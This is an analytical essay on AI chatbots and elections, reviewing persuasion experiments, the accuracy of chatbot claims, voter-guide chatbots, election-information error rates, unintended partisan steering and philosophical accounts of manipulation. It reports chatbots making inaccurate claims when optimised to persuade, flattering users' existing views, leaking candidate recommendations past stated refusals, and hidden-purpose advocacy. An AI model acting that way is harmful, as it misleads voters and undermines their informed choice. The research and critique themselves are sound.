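The Nature study of elections faced this criticism before publication. Nature's file of referees' reports, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, includes the objection that observing which strategies a bot used can't establish which of them worked. An early draft covered only the American experiments, but the published study also includes experiments in Canada and Poland, in which Lin and colleagues told some randomly chosen bots to avoid facts and evidence.

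The restriction weakened the bot that argued for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre. The share of participants who planned to vote for him rose by 2.5 percentage points after the conversation, instead of 7.2. The restriction made no significant difference for Mark Carney's bot or for either candidate's bot in Poland, though vote choice is a coarse measure and may have missed some effects.

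In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let the AI use facts but held it to the elite debaters' pace and message length, which removed its lead over the coached debaters. Models don't reliably keep to a word count, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If the debaters averaged 50 words and the AI had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the new target would be (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 words.

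Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered. Their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much. The conversations had as many turns as before, so people leaving early doesn't explain why the AI lost its advantage.

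Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their average effects. It also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. If that scale is right, the 0.3 points per claim in the Science study is only an average, and a chatbot that already makes dozens of claims would gain little from a few more.

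But slowing the AI changed more than the number of claims. The wait before each reply also gave people time to think of objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may leave less opportunity to do so. The debaters' results also suggest that some claims persuade more than others. Coaching raised their number of claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI made 12 but was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters either chose better claims or persuaded people in ways that the number of claims doesn't measure.

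### Facts change opinions more than they win signatures

In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they had learned from the conversation. In the first experiment, the combinations of model and instructions that participants said taught them most also tended to raise support for the petition most. The correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between reported learning and signing the petition was −0.15. In the second experiment, the two correlations were 0.85 and −0.16.

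The first experiment had only 15 combinations, so the true correlation between learning and signing could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4. Even the top of that range is far below 0.87. The link between learning and opinion may be partly circular, since people who have just changed their minds may explain the change by saying they learned a lot. But people's reasons for changing an opinion do seem to differ from their reasons for signing.

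The results for different instructions in the second experiment are consistent with this. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Signing rose by 21.2 points when the AI helped people plan when and how they would act, by 20.6 when it asked for small commitments before larger ones, and by 23.7 when it could combine all the techniques.

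These differences probably arise because the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about warheads, but may need a reason to fill in the form now. Facts about the action itself could provide one. The AI that raised more money than professional canvassers was instructed to explain what a gift to Save the Children would achieve. That experiment tested only one set of instructions, so it can't show whether those facts were the reason it raised more.

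A campaign would want different chatbots for different voters, because one that wins over opponents with facts may not be the best at getting supporters to the polls.

### How accurate were the claims?

In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the chatbots' messages. Checking that many by hand would have been impractical, so a version of the same model with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

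By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate, and the average score was 77. But accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers told the most persuasive models to use facts.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

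More persuasive chatbots were also less accurate in other comparisons. The later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points. The chatbot with the most persuasive settings made inaccurate claims 30% of the time, compared with an average of 16% in that analysis.

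The most persuasive chatbot also made four times as many claims as average, so the percentage of false claims alone understates how many falsehoods people would hear from it. In an average conversation, a participant would hear about five true claims and one false one. With this chatbot, they would hear about 16 true and seven false. They might learn more facts but also come away with many more false beliefs.

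False claims don't seem to be what makes these chatbots persuasive. David Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." In one condition, the researchers told a large open model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts normally. That test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions gives stronger evidence. Among chatbots that made the same total number of claims, those that made inaccurate claims more often were not significantly more persuasive.

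A likely explanation is that any position has a limited number of strong, well-documented facts in its favour, so a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of them and moves on to doubtful or invented ones.

The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable, however. Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. In the later study of expert persuaders, some AI models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate. Larger open models were more accurate than smaller ones. A developer or campaign that cared about accuracy could choose a better model and test it before using it.

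### Can an AI check another AI's facts?

The accuracy figures depend on the AI that did the checking. To test it, the researchers had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the chatbots' messages. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims. This good agreement makes it unlikely that the main comparisons are an artefact of the checking.

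But a high correlation only shows that humans and the AI ranked the messages similarly. The correlation would be just as high if the AI had scored every message ten points too low, so the overall figure of 81% is less certain than the comparisons between chatbots. All 198 messages also came from the earlier version of GPT-4o, so this test doesn't show whether the AI checks the denser and less accurate messages of other models equally well. GPT-4.5's accuracy when told to use facts was 56% in one experiment and 72% in the next, which suggests that small differences in these percentages don't mean much.

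Some claims are also hard to classify. One of the Nature referees asked whether the claim that Donald Trump managed the pandemic effectively is factual, or an opinion that nobody can fact-check. And a chatbot can mislead people with only true claims by leaving out the facts on the other side, which the accuracy scores don't capture.

These limits matter particularly for the finding by Lin and colleagues in the Nature study that, in the United States, Canada and Poland, bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know", according to Nature Asia. If the training text contains more falsehoods in its arguments for one candidate, a model arguing for that candidate will tend to repeat them, even when instructed to be truthful.

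The checking could also explain part of the difference. An AI checker trained on similar text might be too quick to reject claims that favour the right. Its general agreement with human fact-checkers doesn't rule this out, because it could rank most messages correctly and still score one side slightly too low. The best test would be for fact-checkers with different political views to rate the claims without knowing the AI's ratings. The difference appeared in three countries, so a quirk of one campaign is an unlikely explanation, but a bias in the checking could have affected all three.

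The pro-Trump bot's higher error rate gave it no obvious advantage, since it moved opponents less than the pro-Harris bot did. But voters who use such bots could still end up with more false beliefs on one side than on the other, even if both campaigns give their bots the same instructions.

### Do partisans ignore facts?

Rand thinks the new results go against the prevailing view that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics, Scientific American reports. Many political scientists have doubted that facts persuade partisans. According to theories of motivated reasoning, people judge political evidence partly by whether it suits their own side. If so, appeals to identity and values should work better than evidence, and opponents should be the hardest people to move.

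These findings do count against a strong version of the theory. Facts persuaded people more than moral reframing did, at least when an AI was doing the persuading, and people who initially disagreed moved the most. Using personal information helped only a little, which also suggests that most people respond to the same arguments in similar ways.

Party loyalty still affects how much a source persuades people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT corrected a mistaken belief about economic policy held by each of 2,144 Americans. Some participants had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The message reduced the correction's effect by 28%, but most of the effect remained.

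Partisans in the experiment, who had agreed to listen, did respond to facts, but most kept their original candidate. Outside an experiment, partisans can also avoid unwelcome facts by refusing to listen.

### Evidence or quantity?

People who change their views after hearing facts may be weighing the evidence, or they may just be impressed by how much of it there is. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why messages with more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might raise the chance that a person hears the one argument that matters to them. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

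Several of their results seem to support the view that the quantity of claims is enough to persuade people. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and also with people's sense of having learned something. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

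These results are consistent with people thinking carefully. Suppose a chatbot tells a participant that a policy cut hospital waiting times by 30% in another country. The participant can judge whether this is relevant and how much it should matter, but can't tell without looking it up whether the real figure was 3%. Even someone who weighs evidence carefully will give a plausible false figure the same weight as a true one. But the results do show that people in these conversations couldn't protect themselves from false claims, however carefully they were thinking.

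The ten-month follow-up is slightly more informative. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had merely overwhelmed its listeners, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. Instead, the share of the AI's effect that remained was at least as large as the share for human persuaders. This is weak evidence, because so little of either effect was left.

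A better test would vary the strength and number of claims separately. One group could hear ten strong claims, a second ten weak ones, and a third all twenty. If people weigh evidence, the strong claims should be much more persuasive than the weak ones, and adding the weak ones should help little or even hurt. If people respond to quantity, all twenty should work best, and a chatbot could win arguments by making many weak claims, which would be closer to manipulation on some accounts. Researchers could repeat the test with some false claims and give half the participants time and a search engine to check them. This would show whether people miss false claims because they can't check them or because they don't try.

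## Can an AI inform voters without steering them?

Chatbots that answer from vetted material help voters find facts, and no experiment has clearly shown that they push voters towards one side, though most of the experiments were too small to rule this out. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are not instructed to favour anyone, but they can still steer voters by getting facts wrong, leaving candidates out or recommending a few parties far too often.

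Information can change a vote without steering it. A voter who learns that their usual party opposes something they care about may switch, and few people would object. Steering is better understood as pushing people towards a particular choice whatever their own views, even unintentionally.

### An official voter guide in chatbot form

California mails voters an official guide to the measures on each statewide ballot. The 2024 edition was 144 pages long and combined impartial analyses with arguments written by each measure's supporters and opponents. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) tested whether voters learn more from the guide when they can ask a chatbot questions.

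BallotBot used retrieval-augmented generation. Software searched the guide for passages relevant to the user's question, and a small OpenAI model wrote an answer from them. If the passages didn't contain an answer, BallotBot told the user so, which happened in about 11% of exchanges.

The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters online in October 2024 and randomly assigned each to one of three measures: raising the minimum wage to $18, letting cities expand rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half got BallotBot and half got a digital version of the guide. They could consult it while answering five multiple-choice questions, and each correct answer earned them 20 cents. Two basic questions could be answered from the first page or two about the measure, while three in-depth questions required reading further.

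| Outcome | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Sure of a wrong in-depth answer | 25% | 11% |
| Time spent on a question of their own | 25 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Opened material on another measure | 7% | 12% |
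| Quiz score a week later, without the source | 66% | 66% |

BallotBot helped participants when the answer was hard to find. But in more than a third of exchanges they pasted the quiz question straight into the chatbot, so scores on the in-depth questions partly measure how well BallotBot looks things up rather than what people understood. That would explain why its users knew no more than the others a week later. Quick answers are still useful to someone filling in a ballot at home, who doesn't need to remember them.

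Ash and colleagues also conclude that BallotBot made people better judges of their own performance, because fewer of them were sure of a wrong answer. But wrong answers and overconfident answers both fell by a little over half, so BallotBot's users may have had fewer mistakes to be overconfident about.

The researchers then asked participants how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question, to measure how much effort answering seemed to take. Typical requests were about 45 cents, and on average the chatbot made no difference. But among people who had been shown their quiz score, those who had known little about the measure asked for 6 cents less with BallotBot, and those without a college education asked for 12 cents less. This suggests that a chatbot could help the voters who find official guides hardest to use, but the result for people without a college education comes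 from only 123 participants.

A few participants went back to their source during the following week. Those who reopened BallotBot did better on the second quiz, while those who reopened the guide wrote better explanations of how they planned to vote. These people chose to return, so they may have already differed from the rest. Still, a chatbot may be better for looking up facts, and reading both sides' arguments may be better for forming reasons.

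### Did BallotBot change votes?

After the election, Ash and colleagues asked participants how they had voted. Turnout was about the same in both groups. Among BallotBot users, support was 1 point higher for the minimum wage measure, 8.6 points higher for the rent control measure, and 9 points higher for the crime measure. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the chatbot did not change voting decisions.

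That conclusion is too firm. Only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each measure. For the crime measure, the standard error was 6.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is

9.0 ± 1.96 × 6.3, or about −3 to 21 points.

Averaging the three results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a shift of about 6 points towards "yes", with an interval from about −1 to 13. The true effect could be zero, or it could be larger than the two or three points by which chatbots instructed to persuade shifted Americans' views on Harris and Trump.

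The comparison also can't detect any slant in the guide itself, because both groups used the same material. Official sources may well have such a slant. Swissinfo's *Content of voting booklet found to often decide Swiss votes* reports on research led by political scientist Oliver Strijbis, which found that the content of the Swiss government's booklet shifts voting by more than 15 percentage points, with the strongest effect among centrist voters. A chatbot that faithfully repeated the booklet would presumably pass on much of that influence, and an experiment comparing the two would find no difference.

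In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2024) registered a plan to give 1,000 Swiss voters either a chatbot or the official booklet before the referendums of 9 June 2024. They planned to measure voters' knowledge, confidence and effort, but not which way they voted. The team has run the experiment but hasn't posted any results in the trial registry.

### Telling voters where parties stand

Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues at Columbia University built a chatbot that explains party positions on the issues each user cares about. According to the preprint *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), the chatbot drew balanced information from official party documents. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto's news service, describes three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who didn't identify with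 a party. The chatbot improved their knowledge of where the parties stood by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on other issues. It had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

Sevi suggests that polarization may have discouraged these young Americans from aligning with any party, even after they learned more. She expects that Canadians might respond differently.

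Another possible reason is that the chatbot explained positions and left the comparison to the user. Older voting advice applications ask people policy questions and then show how closely each party matches their answers. In two experiments with such applications during the 2024 UK general election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that the advice moved people's party preferences towards the parties it favoured and affected their votes.

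Such a shift is not necessarily steering, because the advice depends on the voter's own answers, so two people with opposite views should get opposite advice. But someone has to choose the questions, and a questionnaire with ten questions on immigration and one on housing will match people differently from one with those numbers reversed. A chatbot that recommends a party depends on the same kind of choice, but voters can't inspect its questions and scoring as they can with a questionnaire.

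The Stanford AI voter guide provides some evidence on whether chatbots help people vote in line with their own views. It answered questions using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. A preregistered experiment in California and Texas compared voters who used the guide with voters who used whatever source of election information they preferred. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that the guide's users chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences. They also said they were more likely to vote and felt less hostile towards the other party's supporters.

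People's views may match their candidate's more closely because they switched to a candidate who shares their views, or because they adopted the views of the candidate they already supported. Only switching candidates would mean that the guide had helped them vote for what they wanted. Participants also rated the guide as accurate and unbiased, but that is weak evidence that it was, since people in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims.

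### A chatbot or an article?

Voters may not need a chatbot if the source material accounts for most of the effect. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared articles with chatbot conversations in a Caltech-led experiment with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 election. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people encounter it. The researchers used GPT-4o to write refutations of rumours that dead people remained on voter rolls, or that non-citizens were voting in large numbers. Some participants read the refutations as articles, while others discussed the same content with a chatbot. A control group got material on subjects such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real published articles that repeated the rumours.

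The refutations lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. They also made people more doubtful of rumours they hadn't been warned about. The refutations raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points at first, but had no clear effect on it after the election, partly because Republicans became much more confident once their candidate had won.

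Linegar and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article, but the two reduced belief in the rumours about equally. They assigned only 11% of participants to the article, so they could have missed a small difference between the formats. However, an election office can check every word of an article before publishing it, which it can't do for a chatbot's answers.

This chatbot did aim to make people doubt the rumours. It differs from the campaign chatbots in earlier experiments because the researchers chose false claims and gave it facts from a government agency to refute them.

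### Chatbots and web search in the UK

Most people who ask a general chatbot about politics could have searched the web instead. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, 1,147 UK residents each researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. They rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements before and after their research.

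Researching the issues made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and chatbots worked about as well as web search. The overall effect of research was 0.26 on the study's statistical scale. The estimated effect was 0.02 higher for chatbots than for search, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. So the trial provides no evidence that chatbots are worse, but it doesn't prove that the two are equal, because chatbots could be anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. People took 18 minutes on average with chatbots and 20 with search.

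In a separate experiment with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o hidden instructions either to persuade the user of a randomly chosen view or to be sycophantic, supporting whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than an ordinary chatbot did.

This seems to conflict with the British study in which persuasive chatbots moved policy opinions by nearly ten points. One explanation is that the trials measured different things. Crime figures are a matter of fact, which a chatbot may report correctly even while arguing for a side. Opinions on whether prison sentences should be longer depend on values and priorities, so there is more room for persuasion. However, Luettgau and colleagues also measured political views and report that the instructions didn't change them more than an ordinary chatbot did.

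The way they averaged the results may matter more. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and the statistical model they describe doesn't record which side it was. Suppose that arguing for a policy raises support by 10 points and arguing against it lowers support by 10. The average change is then

(10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 0,

even though every participant moved. The sycophantic chatbot has the same problem, because it would make supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed. The studies that found large effects measured movement towards the side the chatbot was arguing for.

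The persuasion studies also compared participants with people who had no persuasive conversation, whereas the comparison group in this trial discussed the same topic with an ordinary chatbot, which gave them facts too. The trial is therefore good evidence that ordinary chatbots can inform people about as well as search does, but poor evidence that persuasive instructions are harmless.

### How often do chatbots get elections wrong?

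A voter who is given the wrong registration deadline can lose the chance to vote, whichever party they support. Estimates of how often chatbots make such mistakes vary widely. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American election-integrity group States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice and found no factual errors the second time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI that found errors in more than a third of answers about elections. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots for a study that NPR reported.

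| Test | Chatbots | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | ChatGPT | Factual error | 8.2% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | Google AI | Factual error | 6.9% |
| States United, early 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | Factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | At least one factual error, election questions | Nearly 36% |
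| IFPG, October 2026 | Seven chatbots | Outdated or inaccurate, voting logistics | 13.9% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Seven chatbots | Could mislead a voter, voting logistics | 5.9% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Seven chatbots | Clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |

These tests differ in their questions, states and definitions of an error, so their results don't show that accuracy rose and then fell. States United's second round covered routine questions in only three states. IFPG's 13.9% figure includes outdated answers, and fewer than half of those could have misled a voter into missing a deadline or a required step.

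Accuracy also varies by chatbot. IFPG found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of its test through the developer interface, where some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. The concern is fair because a consumer app can add instructions and election resources that the bare model lacks. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through both interfaces in a separate internal study and found them similar. If so, the choice of interface doesn't explain much of Claude's error rate, but outsiders can't easily check an internal study. Running the whole test through the consumer apps would resolve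 the question.

### Missing candidates and uneven sources

In States United's second round, ChatGPT made no factual errors but left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor and 35.7% of those about state attorney general. Most of the omissions involved Arizona, where at least nine people were running for governor and the list was still changing.

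Omissions like these probably favour well-known candidates, who appear more often in the web pages that chatbots search. A voter who asks who is running and gets five names out of nine is unlikely to look for the other four. Official lists would solve the problem, but when the chatbots answered questions about candidates, they relied heavily on Wikipedia and almost never linked to a state election site.

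When the Netherlands' data protection authority tested chatbots before the March 2026 municipal elections, the chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, according to Erikson (2026) in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*. She attributes this to a lack of information about local parties. Adam Johnson similarly got little information from ChatGPT about Rachel Fetty Anderson in West Virginia, but its answer included the reason.

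How a voter phrases a question also affects which sources a chatbot uses. When IFPG asked about opponents' criticisms of a candidate, the chatbots generally cited less trustworthy websites. When it asked who was winning a race, all seven commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi.

Predictions like these matter to anyone who votes tactically. Mia Taylor wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, and Claude advised her to back Karen Bass. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Pratt lost and that both Bass and Nithya Raman advanced. With hindsight, the threat was smaller than it had looked, and a voter who preferred Raman could have voted for her. The advice wasn't unreasonable at the time, but it depended on a forecast as well as on Taylor's values.

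An AI can present both sides of a question and still cover them unevenly. The Swiss branch of AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated systems, has been examining Google's AI summaries of referendum questions. Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* reports that the summaries usually give both sides but sometimes explain one at length and barely mention the other. These are first impressions, and the group hasn't yet measured how often this happens or whether the imbalance favours one side overall.

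### Slant that nobody asked for

The Dutch authority's earlier test is the clearest example of unintended steering. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, it checked whether popular chatbots could match voters' opinions to parties. According to Erikson, the chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and overlooked centrist parties. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

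A simple check for left-wing or right-wing bias could miss a problem like this. If a chatbot sends moderate left-wing voters to one large party and moderate right-wing voters to another, its recommendations may look balanced on average, but the parties in between still lose votes from people who agree with them. A model's own answers can also show strong leanings on individual issues that cancel out in an overall score.

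These leanings can influence people who only want information. In a randomized experiment, American voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the same preferences as the chatbot. Neither familiarity with AI nor an interest in politics protected them. The chatbot had this effect without being told to persuade, so this kind of influence could reach many more people than a campaign's chatbot would.

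In the UK trial, however, researching a topic through web search shifted participants' views about as much as using a chatbot did. Both groups agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones afterwards. The facts people found may have favoured progressive views on those topics, or both tools may have led them to similar sources. Luettgau and colleagues note that they didn't test models known for a strong political bias, so their results may understate what such a model could do.

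The way chatbots describe a candidate can also change during a campaign. A study of 16 million chatbot answers from the 2024 presidential race, led by Sarah Cen, found that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over time (Fortune, 2025). Some of that change is desirable, since candidates do and say new things, but a model that passes a neutrality test in June might not pass the same test in October.

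A chatbot that agrees with its users steers them differently, by pushing each voter further in the direction they already lean. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people may rate answers they agree with more highly. A voter who mentions disliking a candidate could then get a less favourable account of that candidate than a supporter would. The UK trial can't show how serious this is, because its averages would hide supporters and opponents moving in opposite directions.

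### What developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published election policies before the 2026 midterms. Anthropic promises that Claude's answers will be accurate and balanced. OpenAI is more specific and says ChatGPT is designed not to manipulate users or nudge them by concealing relevant facts or viewpoints. Google's policy focuses on helping voters find reliable information and preventing abuse. NPR found no such policy from Microsoft or from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes Grok. Meta's policy doesn't mention its chatbot.

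In NPR's test of five chatbots, all but Gemini ended up listing candidates. Claude told a reporter posing as a liberal that it wouldn't say whom to vote for, but when the reporter asked for the most left-leaning candidates on abortion, it produced a "quick list" with one name per race. Grok replied that it couldn't and wouldn't choose for the user, then also supplied a list. Tim Chambers, who led the IFPG research, calls these "leaky refusals".

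Taken together with the Princeton and Yale results, this suggests that tests with one fixed question make the refusals look stronger than they are.

Experts disagree about whether chatbots should refuse to give voting advice. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that a chatbot can give information but shouldn't recommend candidates. Erikson would rather keep the advice available and have independent auditors check its quality. She points out that conventional voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can answer basic questions at any hour without judging the person who asks. She also worries that advertising, which OpenAI has begun testing in ChatGPT, could give a company a reason to direct voters towards sponsored political content.

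Erikson has the better argument, because a refusal does little to prevent steering. Claude's list named the candidates who best fitted the one issue the voter had raised, much as a voting advice application does, but it ignored every other issue. An incomplete list of candidates could influence the same voter more without breaking any rule against recommendations. It also wouldn't clearly break OpenAI's promise not to conceal relevant facts, since ChatGPT may have left names out only because it never found them.

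An audit could test for steering directly. Auditors would write profiles of voters who agree with each party on the ballot, including small and local parties, then pose as those voters and ask the chatbot for advice many times in ordinary conversations. If the chatbot isn't steering, it should name each party about as often as that party's positions match the profiles. The Stanford team plans a related audit comparing a nonpartisan voting assistant called VoteMate with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election question each will answer.

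## When does explaining become manipulation?

A chatbot doesn't manipulate people merely by arguing for one side. If a campaign had its chatbot tell voters things the campaign knew were false, nearly everyone would call it manipulation. The hard case is a chatbot that tells voters only true things but hides that it is trying to win their vote. The main philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about this case, and Google DeepMind has tested chatbots that come close to it.

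### Four explanations of one ballot measure

Suppose a state asks voters to let it borrow $2 billion by selling bonds to repair dams and water pipes. Repaying the bonds over 30 years at 4% interest would cost about $3.5 billion in total. A voter asks a chatbot what the measure would do, and the answer depends on the chatbot.

- **The balanced chatbot** describes the repairs, the full cost and the main arguments on both sides.
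- **The open advocate** says that it works for the Yes campaign, then explains how much water the old pipes lose and which towns would get repairs first. It doesn't mention the interest or the opponents' case.
- **The hidden advocate** gives the same facts in the same words but calls itself a "water measure helper" and leaves out the campaign's name.
- **The fabricator** says openly that it works for the Yes campaign, but claims that the repairs will cut household water bills by 30%, a figure nobody has calculated.

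### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, you manipulate someone when you deliberately influence their decision in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), describes their view as especially influential.

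In an example from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, your friends think you should drink less and secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink that evening. The three writers say your friends manipulated you, even if the articles are accurate and you are glad of the decision, because you never had the chance to take the plan into account. If your friends had told you to drink less, you could have weighed their advice like any other.

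The hidden advocate resembles these friends. The voter can see every fact it uses and knows that facts can change minds, so only its purpose is hidden. Some philosophers, including Radim Belohrad, say that manipulators hide their real intentions and pretend to have others.

The usual counterexample is a tactic that everyone can see. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and a person who openly makes a friend feel guilty hide nothing, yet people commonly call both manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that neither is manipulation. They argue that pressure too strong to resist is coercion, and that someone who could have resisted but gave in made their own choice for a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

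Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, objects instead that it's hard to say what must be disclosed. Does a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets also have to explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say it doesn't, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But if smokers learned that alcohol companies had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that people would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated.

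This is a useful standard for chatbots. A campaign wouldn't have to explain how language models work or why facts persuade people, but it would have to correct a voter's reasonable assumption that a "water measure helper" has no stake in the result.

### Bypassing reason

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) defines words or actions as manipulative when they don't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect on a choice. Under this definition, manipulation doesn't have to involve hiding anything. He objects to manipulation because it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and because it may lead them to choose what is good for the manipulator instead of what is good for them.

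Other philosophers say more simply that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that covers little more than hypnosis or a hypothetical subliminal advert that worked. It leaves out a candidate who quotes the Bible so that religious voters will think he is like them, because his tactic works only if they reason. They have to infer that he shares their values and decide that this is a good reason to vote for him.

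A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but this includes too much. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression, although one day's clothes are little evidence of how they will work. A photograph of a diseased lung may discourage smoking even if the smoker learns nothing new from it. Few people would call either manipulative.

One reply is that emotions can be part of good reasoning, so a smoker who fears lung disease is responding sensibly to a real danger. That may be right, but it leaves open which emotional appeals are acceptable, which the definition was supposed to settle. Sunstein's word "sufficiently" has a similar problem, because people who disagree about whether a message is manipulative will probably also disagree about how much reflection is enough. He seems to accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,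 he doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea and thinks an approximate one is good enough for deciding what the law should forbid.

In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein gives the example of people whom social media keeps engaged for hours. That fits his definition of manipulation more easily than a chatbot listing facts about water pipes does. Even a chatbot that fabricates facts doesn't literally bypass reason, since a voter who votes yes because they believe bills will fall by 30% is reasoning well from a false premise.

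### Faulty mental states

In Noggle's own account, which he first set out in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* argues against this view but calls it the most influential account and concedes that it avoids the counterexamples to rival accounts. On this view, the photograph of the lung is not manipulative, because fear is a fitting response to lung disease, and the open guilt trip is manipulative if the guilt is excessive.

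Nagging is harder to explain. The parent who buys the phone may have no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions and may just be tired of the subject. Noggle answered in a 2025 book by widening the account so that manipulation means getting someone to make a mistake, including acting against their own better judgement. This covers the parent who gives in while still thinking the phone is a bad idea. It doesn't cover one who sensibly decides that a quiet house is worth the money, though perhaps that parent has struck a bargain and hasn't been manipulated.

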